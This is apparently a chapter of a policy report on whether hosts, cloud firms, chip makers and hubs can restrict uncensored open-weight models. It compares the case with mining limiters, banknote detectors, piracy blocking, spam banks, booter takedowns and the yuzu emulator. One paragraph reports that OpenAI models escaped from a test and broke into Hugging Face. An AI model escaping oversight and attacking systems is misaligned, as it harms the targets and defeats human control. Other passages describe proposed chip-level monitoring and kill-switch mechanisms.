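Much of the current use also passes through companies that could be ordered to stop serving a model. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. All of this traffic goes through such companies, and none of it requires the customer to hold a copy of the model. The Chinese share may be lower elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers are probably keener on cheap models than most businesses are.

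Private copies matter a great deal if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. MacCarthy cites a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked. If it would have, one person with a copy would be enough to start a pandemic, even if every bank obeyed the law.

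A ban would also take useful models away from defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safety filters interfered because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. According to Uren, GLM helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone. A ban would have deprived Hugging Face of GLM without preventing an attacker from using it.

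China may restrict the supply of open-weight models before the United States does. Uren describes reports that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new ones, partly because somebody will strip the safeguards from each model. A Chinese order to keep weights private would prevent the first download, which no American rule for hosts can do, but it would not remove models already released.

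### The free-speech objection

A US ban on publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. NTIA collected arguments on both sides in 2024. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that people have a protected interest in publishing weights because weights convey information to a computer, as compiled software does. Mozilla pointed to court decisions that treat source code as expressive. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

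The comparison of model weights with source code goes back to a dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when US export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The comparison is weaker for weights because nobody reads billions of them for the ideas they contain. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, which they can't do through a hosted service.

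Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts generally expect officials who license speech to decide quickly and allow prompt access to a judge. These safeguards would place little burden on a careful regulator, and they would protect the scheme if a court later decided that weights are speech. They would also give developers the right to challenge decisions, which Zittrain wanted for blocked websites.

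The objection is stronger against some government measures than others. It is strongest against an order to Hugging Face to remove a file, because that restricts publication. An order to Amazon to stop selling a model's answers looks more like ordinary business regulation, although Amazon could argue that the answers are speech too. The objection is weakest against a rule about what the Pentagon buys, because the government has wide freedom to choose its own software.

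The Supreme Court has also limited informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A hub could cite the decision if an official threatened it over a lawful model. The decision would not have helped Civitai, because its payment processors acted on their own.

### Who would notice

| Measure | Companies and hosts | Someone with a copy at home |
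|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export directive | Every customer of two models lost access | No copies existed |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | Contractors must stop using it | No effect |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models (dropped) | Hosts would drop the models or charge more | Existing copies would still work |
| California's AB 621 | Suppliers risk penalties if they keep serving a nudify site | No supplier to withdraw |
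| British offence | Knowing suppliers risk prosecution | Possessing a covered tool is a crime |

A cloud company can easily remove a model from its own catalogue, but it doesn't normally inspect what customers load onto rented machines. It can much more easily check who those customers are. The Commerce Department relied on this in November 2026, when it introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the test, which depends on where the customer or its parent company is based, so an American renting a machine to run a banned model would pass.

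A cloud company could still act on a complaint, and the customer would lose the machine that day. This threatens users of very large models, because most of them need a host. One such model is Reflection AI's Beam, an American open-weight model from October 2026 with 501 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model that writes horror stories runs on a home graphics card, so its users don't need a host.

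## What hardware vendors have tried to restrict

A restriction in a graphics card or its driver would work offline, and users couldn't remove it by switching to another runtime. But the card would have to recognise the model first.

### What a graphics card can tell about a model

When a runtime loads a model, it copies the weights into the card's memory as large grids of numbers called matrices. For each new token, the runtime has the card multiply these matrices by lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A typical matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so multiplying it by one list takes about 34 million additions and multiplications. The card receives the size and location of each matrix, but not the model's name or any description of what the model will refuse.

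Removing a model's refusals changes some of its weights but not the size of its weight matrices, so the card performs the same operations in the same order and uses about the same time and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and memory traffic, in data centres where nobody was trying to fool them. These signs may distinguish training from a weather simulation, but not Meta's Llama from a copy with its refusals removed.

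A fingerprint check in the driver would fail as easily as a blocklist in a runtime. A more practical design would let the card run only weights signed by an approved party. The card would also have to reject any driver or runtime that its maker had not approved, because an unapproved program could submit a signed model for checking and then run a different one.

Outsiders could use attestation to get cryptographic proof of what a machine is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it uses the key to sign a report on its own state. Nvidia's H100 data-centre card can already do this. A bank could refuse to send its data to a rented machine that failed the check. But a home user who is offline doesn't have to prove anything to anyone, so the card itself would have to block the model.

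Such a card would be much less useful for everything else. Games and scientific programs multiply matrices too, and if the card exempted them, a runtime could pose as one of them. Every programmer would therefore need the maker's approval, which would conflict with how Nvidia sells its cards. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia pointed out that its cards are programmable and that users constantly find new applications for them, including gene sequencing, but it also announced that it would restrict one application, cryptocurrency mining.

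### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that gamers wanted, Nvidia announced that its next gaming card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at half speed. It also launched a separate line of products for professional miners. It later called the restricted cards Lite Hash Rate, after the hashes, or calculations, that miners perform.

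The driver for Nvidia's RTX 3060 slowed the card when it detected specific features of Ethereum's mining algorithm. According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, this cut the card's speed from 40–45 million hashes a second to 20–25 million. Nvidia said that users could not remove the limit because the driver, chip and firmware verified one another through a "secure handshake". PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported that cards people already owned kept their full speed.

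Nvidia made the first serious mistake in mid-March 2021, when it accidentally released a developer driver that removed the Ethereum mining limit in some configurations, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. It restored the limit in a later driver and extended it to other new cards in May. By August, the mining-software company NiceHash could reach 70% of full speed. On 7 May 2022 it announced that it could unlock some cards completely, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported. Only two models remained limited, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, and by 19 May NiceHash had unlocked 90% of their performance too.

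The extended limit partly failed after about three months and failed almost completely after a year. It still cost miners money in the meantime, since a card at 70% speed earns 30% less. It is hard to say whether more cards reached gamers. The Block noted that prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, but weaker demand from miners or better supply could also explain that.

Nvidia had unusually good conditions for limiting Ethereum mining, because it controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver, and every miner had to perform the same distinctive calculation. An uncensored model, by contrast, performs the same calculations as the original. A limit on models might do better in one respect, because most hobbyists would lack the miners' strong financial reason to break it. But NiceHash put its workaround into ordinary mining software, so miners needed no skill to benefit from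 it, and one capable programmer could do the same for everyone who runs models at home.

### Banknotes in copiers and image editors

A much narrower restriction, which stops many colour copiers from copying banknotes, has lasted for more than twenty years. In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified a pattern of five small rings that triggers the block and named it the EURion constellation. Image editors use a separate detector from the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, an association of central banks. Adobe added this detector to Photoshop in 2003 to block images of protected notes. Manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily.

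Banknotes are easy to detect because the central bank controls what they look like. It can print the same pattern on millions of notes and give manufacturers a detector for it. Holiday photographs almost never contain the pattern, so few lawful users notice the restriction. A counterfeiter can't leave out a visible part of the design without making the fake less convincing.

The maker of an uncensored model can leave out any label without changing how the model works. A developer might hide a watermark in the original weights that survives later changes, but it would also mark every harmless model built from them, so the graphics card would still need another way to identify the few that no longer refuse.

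The banknote system also has gaps. The free image editor GIMP doesn't include the detector, and old versions of other programs still work. The system has survived largely because it costs manufacturers little and annoys few customers, so its survival isn't evidence that it stops skilled counterfeiters. It probably works best against people tempted to copy a note on the office machine.

### Printers that would refuse to make gun parts

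Gun parts are harder for a 3D printer to recognize, because nobody marks their designs. But a gun part has to fit the rest of the gun, which limits its shape. Two laws from 2026 could require printers to compare each design with known gun parts and reject close matches. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) quotes an employee of Physna, a company that develops shape-matching technology, who considers the technology ready for this use. The head of a trade association that supports the laws said "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere. A critic at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that a printer might mistake an S-shaped wall hanger for a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

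New York's governor signed the first of these laws on 27 May 2026. The state must convene a working group within 90 days, and the group has a year to recommend standards. Officials then have nine months to publish rules, which take effect a year later, according to Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*. If every step takes the full time, printers will have to comply from about May 2029. But under New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), if the working group finds that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to make any rules until the group changes its mind. The state may also build a library of gun designs and share it with manufacturers.

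California's law, signed on 26 September, depends on ASTM International, a private standards organisation. From July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue guidance, and a ban on selling printers without the technology begins a year after that. The ban could start as late as mid-2032. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026). Stevenson, in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, thinks ASTM is very unlikely to publish a standard, and that the law would have no effect without one.

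Many 3D printers let their owners replace the firmware, the software that controls the machine, with an open-source version. This could remove the blocking, much as a fork of llama.cpp could remove a gate. The bill that California's Assembly passed would have made it a misdemeanour to disable or circumvent the blocking, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The bill allowed open-source tools only if they included compliant blocking software, a condition EFF considered unrealistic for volunteer developers.

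The final law dropped the criminal offense and regulates only sales. It doesn't forbid owners to change their printers' firmware, and it places no duty on people who publish firmware but don't sell printers. But the department could write a standard that requires new printers to reject unapproved firmware. In New York, the working group must recommend safeguards against circumvention, which could lead to the same result.

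California's law also doesn't require owners of existing 3D printers to change them, and the trade association estimates that more than 3 million are in use worldwide. EFF pointed out that buyers could get around New York's proposal by building a printer from widely available equipment.

Both legislatures wanted printers to block guns, but neither was confident enough in the technology to require it unconditionally. A similar rule for graphics cards would be even less likely to pass a feasibility test, because a printer receives the shape of the object it will make, but nobody can predict from the billions of numbers sent to a graphics card how they will affect a conversation.

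### Controls that researchers propose for AI chips

Most proposals for AI chips avoid this problem because they don't depend on evaluating the model. They would limit how much computing a chip does, restrict where it can be used, or require its owner to hold a valid licence. Ansari assesses twenty such mechanisms in a paper on hardware, a companion to the study of controls on running models.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is one of the most ambitious proposals. A second processor would sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor all instructions and data passing in or out. It could, for example, count the chip's operations or stop the chip when a licence expired. If someone broke the seal, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

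Another design spreads thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip, each of which needs regular cryptographic permission to keep working. With 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 switches would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, but Ansari doubts that such small circuits could include enough protection against attack. In a scheme described by the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

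Location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

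Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term, while FlexHEG and off-switches still need research and development. One estimate is that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Mechanisms that already work include cloud billing records, inspections, account suspensions and export controls, but none of these operates inside a home computer. In Ansari's other study, twelve of the twenty controls on running models have a close hardware counterpart, but some of these twelve, such as customer identity checks, also depend on a cloud company.

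### Why the proposals concern data centres

These proposals mostly aim to control the training of the most powerful models, which takes thousands of expensive chips in large buildings. Governments can find the buildings, and only a few companies make the chips. One person using a small model leaves no comparable trace. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so a thousand-word horror story takes about 20 trillion operations. An RTX 3060 can do that in about two seconds, so a meter strict enough to detect the story would also stop almost every game.

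Ansari cites a similar warning that lowering the thresholds to catch small AI systems would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses. An expired licence could disable a home graphics card completely, but that would block games as well as the uncensored model. Knowing the card's location wouldn't help either, because it wouldn't reveal whether the person using the model was a novelist or a blackmailer.

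The proposed security standard also suits data centres better. Ansari argues that chips don't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering costs more than compliance for most owners and leaves evidence when a government does it. Inspectors can look for that evidence in a data centre, but nobody is going to inspect graphics cards in millions of homes.

The two kinds of hardware overlap somewhat. US export rules in 2023 also stopped Nvidia from selling the RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, in China. A location rule based on performance could therefore cover some home users, but it would not depend on which model they ran.

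### What Nvidia will and won't build

Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers and hostile actors something to exploit. Reber distinguished this from optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for erasing a lost phone. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to be emphatic, because Chinese regulators had just summoned it over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

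Nvidia seems more flexible about location. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. As drafted, it would require a way to track the chips, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about Foster's account.

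If Foster is right, the two positions are still compatible, since a chip can report its location without anyone being able to switch it off. In November the Chip Security Act was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence act. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding three chip-export bills to the defence act, including one that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defence act, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

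Nvidia has little reason to restrict models voluntarily. Its limit on cryptocurrency mining helped keep gamers happy while it sold miners a different product. People who run models at home are good customers, and if Nvidia refused to run some of their models, they could buy from AMD, Intel or Apple and keep using llama.cpp. A federal law could bind all four companies because they are American, but it would have less power over a Chinese maker such as Huawei.

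### Cards already in people's homes

Even a law that covered every maker would at first affect only new cards. If owners replaced a sixth of all cards each year, two thirds of the cards in use would still be unrestricted after two years. People who wanted uncensored models would presumably keep their old cards longest or buy second-hand ones. The RTX 3090, released in 2020, has 24 gigabytes of memory, nearly five times what the compressed 8-billion-parameter model takes up.

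A driver update could restrict cards that people already own, and gamers often need new drivers for new games. But someone could keep an old driver on a computer used only for AI. AMD's main graphics driver for Linux is open source, so programmers could also remove a restriction from it and publish the result. Nvidia did not apply its mining limit to older cards, so that case does not show whether a restriction added by an update would work.

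Users could also avoid the card by running the model on the main processor. A runtime has to read nearly all the weights from memory for each token, which makes memory speed a rough limit on how fast it can write. A recent desktop computer can read about 80 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory, so with a five-gigabyte model it could write up to 16 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

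## What happened in comparable markets for piracy, spam and emulators

The earlier estimate of how much a block reduces use assumed that 70% of affected users would find another route, because nobody has measured that share for local models. In some older markets, researchers tracked users or sellers before and after an intermediary acted. Some of the most careful measurements are of film piracy.

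### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts ordered six internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block piracy sites in several rounds. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three of these rounds. The providers blocked the Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site, in May 2012, another 19 video sites in November 2013, and 53 more in November 2014. The films stayed on the internet and only became harder to reach.

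A tracking company had installed software on volunteers' computers that recorded which sites they visited. Nearly everyone in the country faced the same blocks, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Danaher and colleagues instead compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, for whom a block changed little. For each kind of site, their model was roughly:

percentage change in visits = change common to all users + β × earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites

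β measures the effect of the block if heavy and light users' habits would have changed at the same rate without it. In the 2014 round, which covered 24,620 people, β was about 1% for paid streaming sites such as Netflix. So someone who had made ten visits a month to the blocked sites increased their streaming visits by about 10% more than someone who had made none.

The table shows the changes that Danaher and colleagues attribute to each round. Torrent sites help users fetch files from one another, while cyberlockers store files on their own servers. A VPN gets around a block by making the user appear to be in another country.

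| Round | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, one site | More torrent visits | More visits | No lasting change |
| 2013, 19 sites | Fewer cyberlocker visits, no fall in torrent visits | More visits | 8% more visits |
| 2014, 53 sites | Fewer visits | No clear change | 7–12% more visits |

Blocking many sites did more than blocking one, probably because users ran out of alternatives they already knew. Finding a new piracy site takes time, and an unfamiliar one may carry malware. In 2013, visits to cyberlockers fell but visits to torrent sites did not. Several of the sites blocked that year were lists of links to cyberlockers, so losing them made the cyberlockers' files harder to find. Danaher and colleagues also considered whether a large round of blocks frightened people, but fear should have reduced visits to torrent sites too.

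The 2014 round of site blocking seems to have reduced piracy overall. Visits to all the piracy sites in the data fell by about 27%, if the study's averages are weighted by the size of each group. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, since heavy users' visits to the unblocked sites were already falling slightly. Most of the lost visits did not turn into paid viewing. The 7–12% rise in paid streaming visits amounts to one extra visit per affected person every four to six months.

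The 2012 data do not clearly show pure displacement, although the result is usually described that way. The heaviest users' monthly visits to the Pirate Bay fell from 231 to 12, but their visits to other torrent sites rose by only about 22. Lighter users visited other torrent sites less than before. The missing visits may have gone to copies of the Pirate Bay at addresses the researchers did not track, or people may have needed fewer visits to get the same films. The study is good evidence that the block did not send people to Netflix, but weaker evidence that they pirated as much as before. However, a Dutch study that Danaher and colleagues cite found no lasting fall in total piracy after a similar block.

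Removing files worked better than removing links to them. Studies found that digital film revenues rose by 6.5–8.5% after the closure of Megaupload, a file-hosting site with more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. New link sites replaced Kino.to, a German site that only provided links, after it was shut down. An uncensored model is harder to remove than Megaupload's collection, because one user with a five-gigabyte file can supply everybody else.

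Film viewers also return to their source far more often than many users of local models do. People usually watch a film once and then want a different one, so a block affects them again within days. They may also be able to watch the film legally on Netflix. Danaher and colleagues followed users for only three months after each round of blocking, so heavy users may later have found new piracy sites they trusted. The film industry's trade association funds their research programme through unrestricted gifts, although the researchers say it had no control over the work.

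### Moving pirate links down the page

A search engine can make a site harder to find without blocking it. Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019) tested the effect in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, using their own search engine. American participants chose a film they wanted to see from a list of 50 and looked for a copy online. Each received a $20 prepaid card and could keep whatever they did not spend, so a pirated copy still saved them money.

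The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the search results. With ordinary results from a major search engine, 80% of participants got the film lawfully. The share was 94% when they put lawful sellers in the top three places on every page and removed pirate links from the first page, and 57% when they favoured pirate sites in the same way.

Promoting lawful sellers therefore cut the share of people who pirated the film from 20% to under 6%, although pirate links were still available on later pages. That would put *d* at about 0.28, far below the 0.7 assumed in the earlier estimate. Even among people whose first search suggested that they wanted a pirated copy, 15 of 17 bought a lawful one when the results favoured it, compared with 4 of 12 who saw ordinary results.

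In a second experiment with college-aged participants, changing only the first three results raised the lawful share from 62% to 76%, and the stronger version raised it to 92%.

The groups were small, and each person looked for one film only once. A real user who finds a good pirate site can return to it without searching again. The participants also had a lawful copy of the same film available. A search engine could similarly promote ordinary models above uncensored ones, and a novelist might accept the substitute, but someone who wants help with a scam would have no use for a model that refuses.

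### The banks behind spam

Much of the spam of the early 2010s advertised medicines and counterfeit software, and the sellers needed a bank to accept card payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers, who found that three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. A seller could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks, and the old bank might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had held back to cover refunds.

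Owners of brands such as Viagra targeted the sellers' bank accounts. An investigator would buy something from a seller's website, and the card network would trace the payment to the seller's bank, which faced fines if it kept the account open. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

McCoy and colleagues ordered from these sellers for two years and knew which accounts had drawn complaints. When an account stopped working, they recorded where the seller's next payment went. The table covers 233 such accounts, 48 of which had drawn a complaint.

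| What happened next | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Payment through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly pushed medicine sellers to other banks. These sellers were no more likely to stop taking orders than those whose accounts had closed for other reasons. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, though this is based on only 16 accounts with complaints.

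Persistence probably explains much of the difference. One large software company pursued every seller of counterfeit software and complained again whenever a seller found a new bank. In late 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the sellers' programmes had closed, though two survived by dropping the company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands.

Sellers of medicines had more ways to adapt. Some disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Others tried to keep investigators out by asking customers for photo ID, which also drove away ordinary buyers. One marketer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

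McCoy and colleagues measured whether sellers could take money, which is weak evidence of what happened to their customers. Someone who could no longer buy counterfeit software could download a free copy from a site like the Pirate Bay, so use probably fell much less than sales. The fall in Civitai's sales is poor evidence about use for the same reason.

### Sellers of denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. The customer needs the booter's servers for every attack, so this market resembles hosted AI more than a downloaded model.

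*Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how Karami, Park and McCoy monitored 23 booters and reported their PayPal accounts to the company, which investigated and froze them. Before this, 70–80% of the booters could take PayPal payments on a typical day. The share fell to about half within a day or two and later fluctuated between 10% and 30%. Seven booters closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

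Bitcoin was a poor replacement for PayPal. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found that customers who had used PayPal and similar methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Many booters kept opening new PayPal accounts even after losing the money in their old ones, which suggests that Bitcoin brought in fewer customers. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, examined a database that a hacker had leaked from one large booter, vDOS, and found that it had earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that vDOS's revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 a month, just before PayPal acted, to just over $20,000 in its last full month.

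vDOS's revenue fell by about half, much like the number of people buying Civitai's Buzz after it lost card payments. But customers who left vDOS may have bought attacks from another booter, so its accounts cannot show whether the total number of attacks fell.

A later police operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Police seized another 13 in May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked visits to the booters and used several independent records of attacks around the world, which makes it possible to compare individual sellers with the whole market.

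More than half of the sites seized in December came back, typically within a day. The returning sites had 80–90% less traffic than before, but that drop overstates the operation's effect on the market. Worldwide attacks fell by only 20–40%, and the effect lasted six weeks at most. All the booters seized in May returned, typically within two days, and that round had little effect on attacks.

Customers evidently found other sellers, or the remaining sellers' customers launched more attacks. Judging any removal by what happens to its target can therefore be misleading.

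A much cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the apparent effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

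Many booter customers wrongly believed that they were doing nothing illegal, so a warning could correct that belief. A similar warning would do little to deter downloads of uncensored models in general, because downloading one is usually lawful.

### What became of yuzu

The closest parallel to a runtime is an emulator, a program that imitates a games console so that the console's games run on a computer. The emulator yuzu imitated the Nintendo Switch. Like llama.cpp, it was free and open source, and it needed files that users got elsewhere. Nintendo sued yuzu's makers in February 2024, arguing that the program unlawfully got around the Switch's copy protection. About a week later, the makers agreed to pay $2.4 million and close the project.

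By then the code had spread widely, and that spring GitHub removed 8,535 copies of it after a complaint from Nintendo. Copying a project on GitHub takes one click, so most of these were probably exact duplicates, and few of their owners are likely to have planned to develop an emulator.

Far fewer people continued developing Yuzu. At least five successors appeared: Suyu, Sudachi, Torzu, Citron and Eden. Suyu started within weeks but soon lost its hosting on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, so its developers moved the code to their own server. Citron and Eden were still releasing new versions in 2025. Players could also use Ryujinx, an independent emulator, until its lead developer closed it in October 2024 under an agreement with Nintendo. Programmers then forked Ryujinx as well.

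Nintendo therefore disrupted development much more than access. The original team left, and its successors had to find contributors and hosting and win users' trust while facing the same legal threat. But anyone who had installed yuzu could keep playing the games it already supported. The number of successors does not measure how many players gave up, so we cannot use this case to estimate *d*.

If a runtime were shut down, its successors would probably have harder work than yuzu's did, because model designs change much more than a console's hardware does. But a fork made only to remove a gate could copy from a project that was still active, which yuzu's successors could not do. Nintendo's legal argument would also be hard to use against a runtime, since open-weight models normally have no copy protection to get around.

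### Gab and the makers of Mastodon apps

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, shows what the makers of other programs can do about an unwelcome fork. In July 2019 it moved to its own fork of Mastodon, open-source software for running social networks that can exchange posts. Mastodon's developers objected, but their licence allowed anyone to use the code.

The move could also have helped Gab get onto phones. Apple and Google had kept Gab's own app out of their stores, but existing Mastodon apps could in principle connect to the new version. The makers of several of these apps, including Tusky and Toot!, blocked Gab's address, and many Mastodon servers refused to exchange posts with Gab. People could still use Gab in a browser.

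These blocks worked, to the extent they did, because an app has to contact Gab's servers at a known address. The maker of a phone app could similarly refuse to connect to a hosted service for uncensored models, but a model file on the phone has no address to block. In Gab's case, many small developers also acted on their own convictions, without a court order. Makers of runtimes whose users value freedom from filters are less likely to do the same.

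### When use fell and when it moved

The table compares the conditions in each market and names the part of local AI that it most resembles.

| Market | Needed again? | Paid for? | Lawful substitute? | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film piracy | For each new film | Usually not | Paid streaming | Downloads of new models |
| Spam-advertised software | Seldom | Yes | The genuine product | Paid access to models |
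| Spam-advertised medicines | Often | Yes | Ordinary pharmacies | Paid access to models |
| Attack services | For every attack | Yes | None | Hosted uncensored models |
| yuzu | For updates | Mostly not | A Switch and its games | Runtimes |
| Gab | For every visit | Mostly not | Other social networks | Phone apps for hosted models |

The clearest fall in total use came when British internet providers blocked many piracy sites at once and users had a lawful way to watch films. The experiment with search results suggests that the lawful substitute matters a great deal, because even people looking for a pirated copy often accepted it. But enforcement did not have a lasting effect just because users needed a service repeatedly. Booter customers depended on someone else's servers for every attack, yet attacks recovered within six weeks after police seized half the market.

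The recovery also suggests that *d* changes over time. It may be low in the first week, when people are still looking for alternatives, and much higher two months later, when somebody has posted a list. The software company prevented this by targeting each new bank account as it appeared. A hub could try the same with reposted models, but it would have to recognise altered copies and persuade other hubs to cooperate. The archive of Civitai's banned models stayed on Hugging Face partly because nobody pursued it that way.

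Except in the yuzu case, intermediaries also had an easier task because few people already had a lasting supply of what they wanted (*h* was close to zero). A pirate who has watched a film wants another, and a booter's customer has nothing left once an attack ends. The reductions that researchers measured for piracy and attacks are therefore probably larger than the same pressure would achieve against models that people already run offline.
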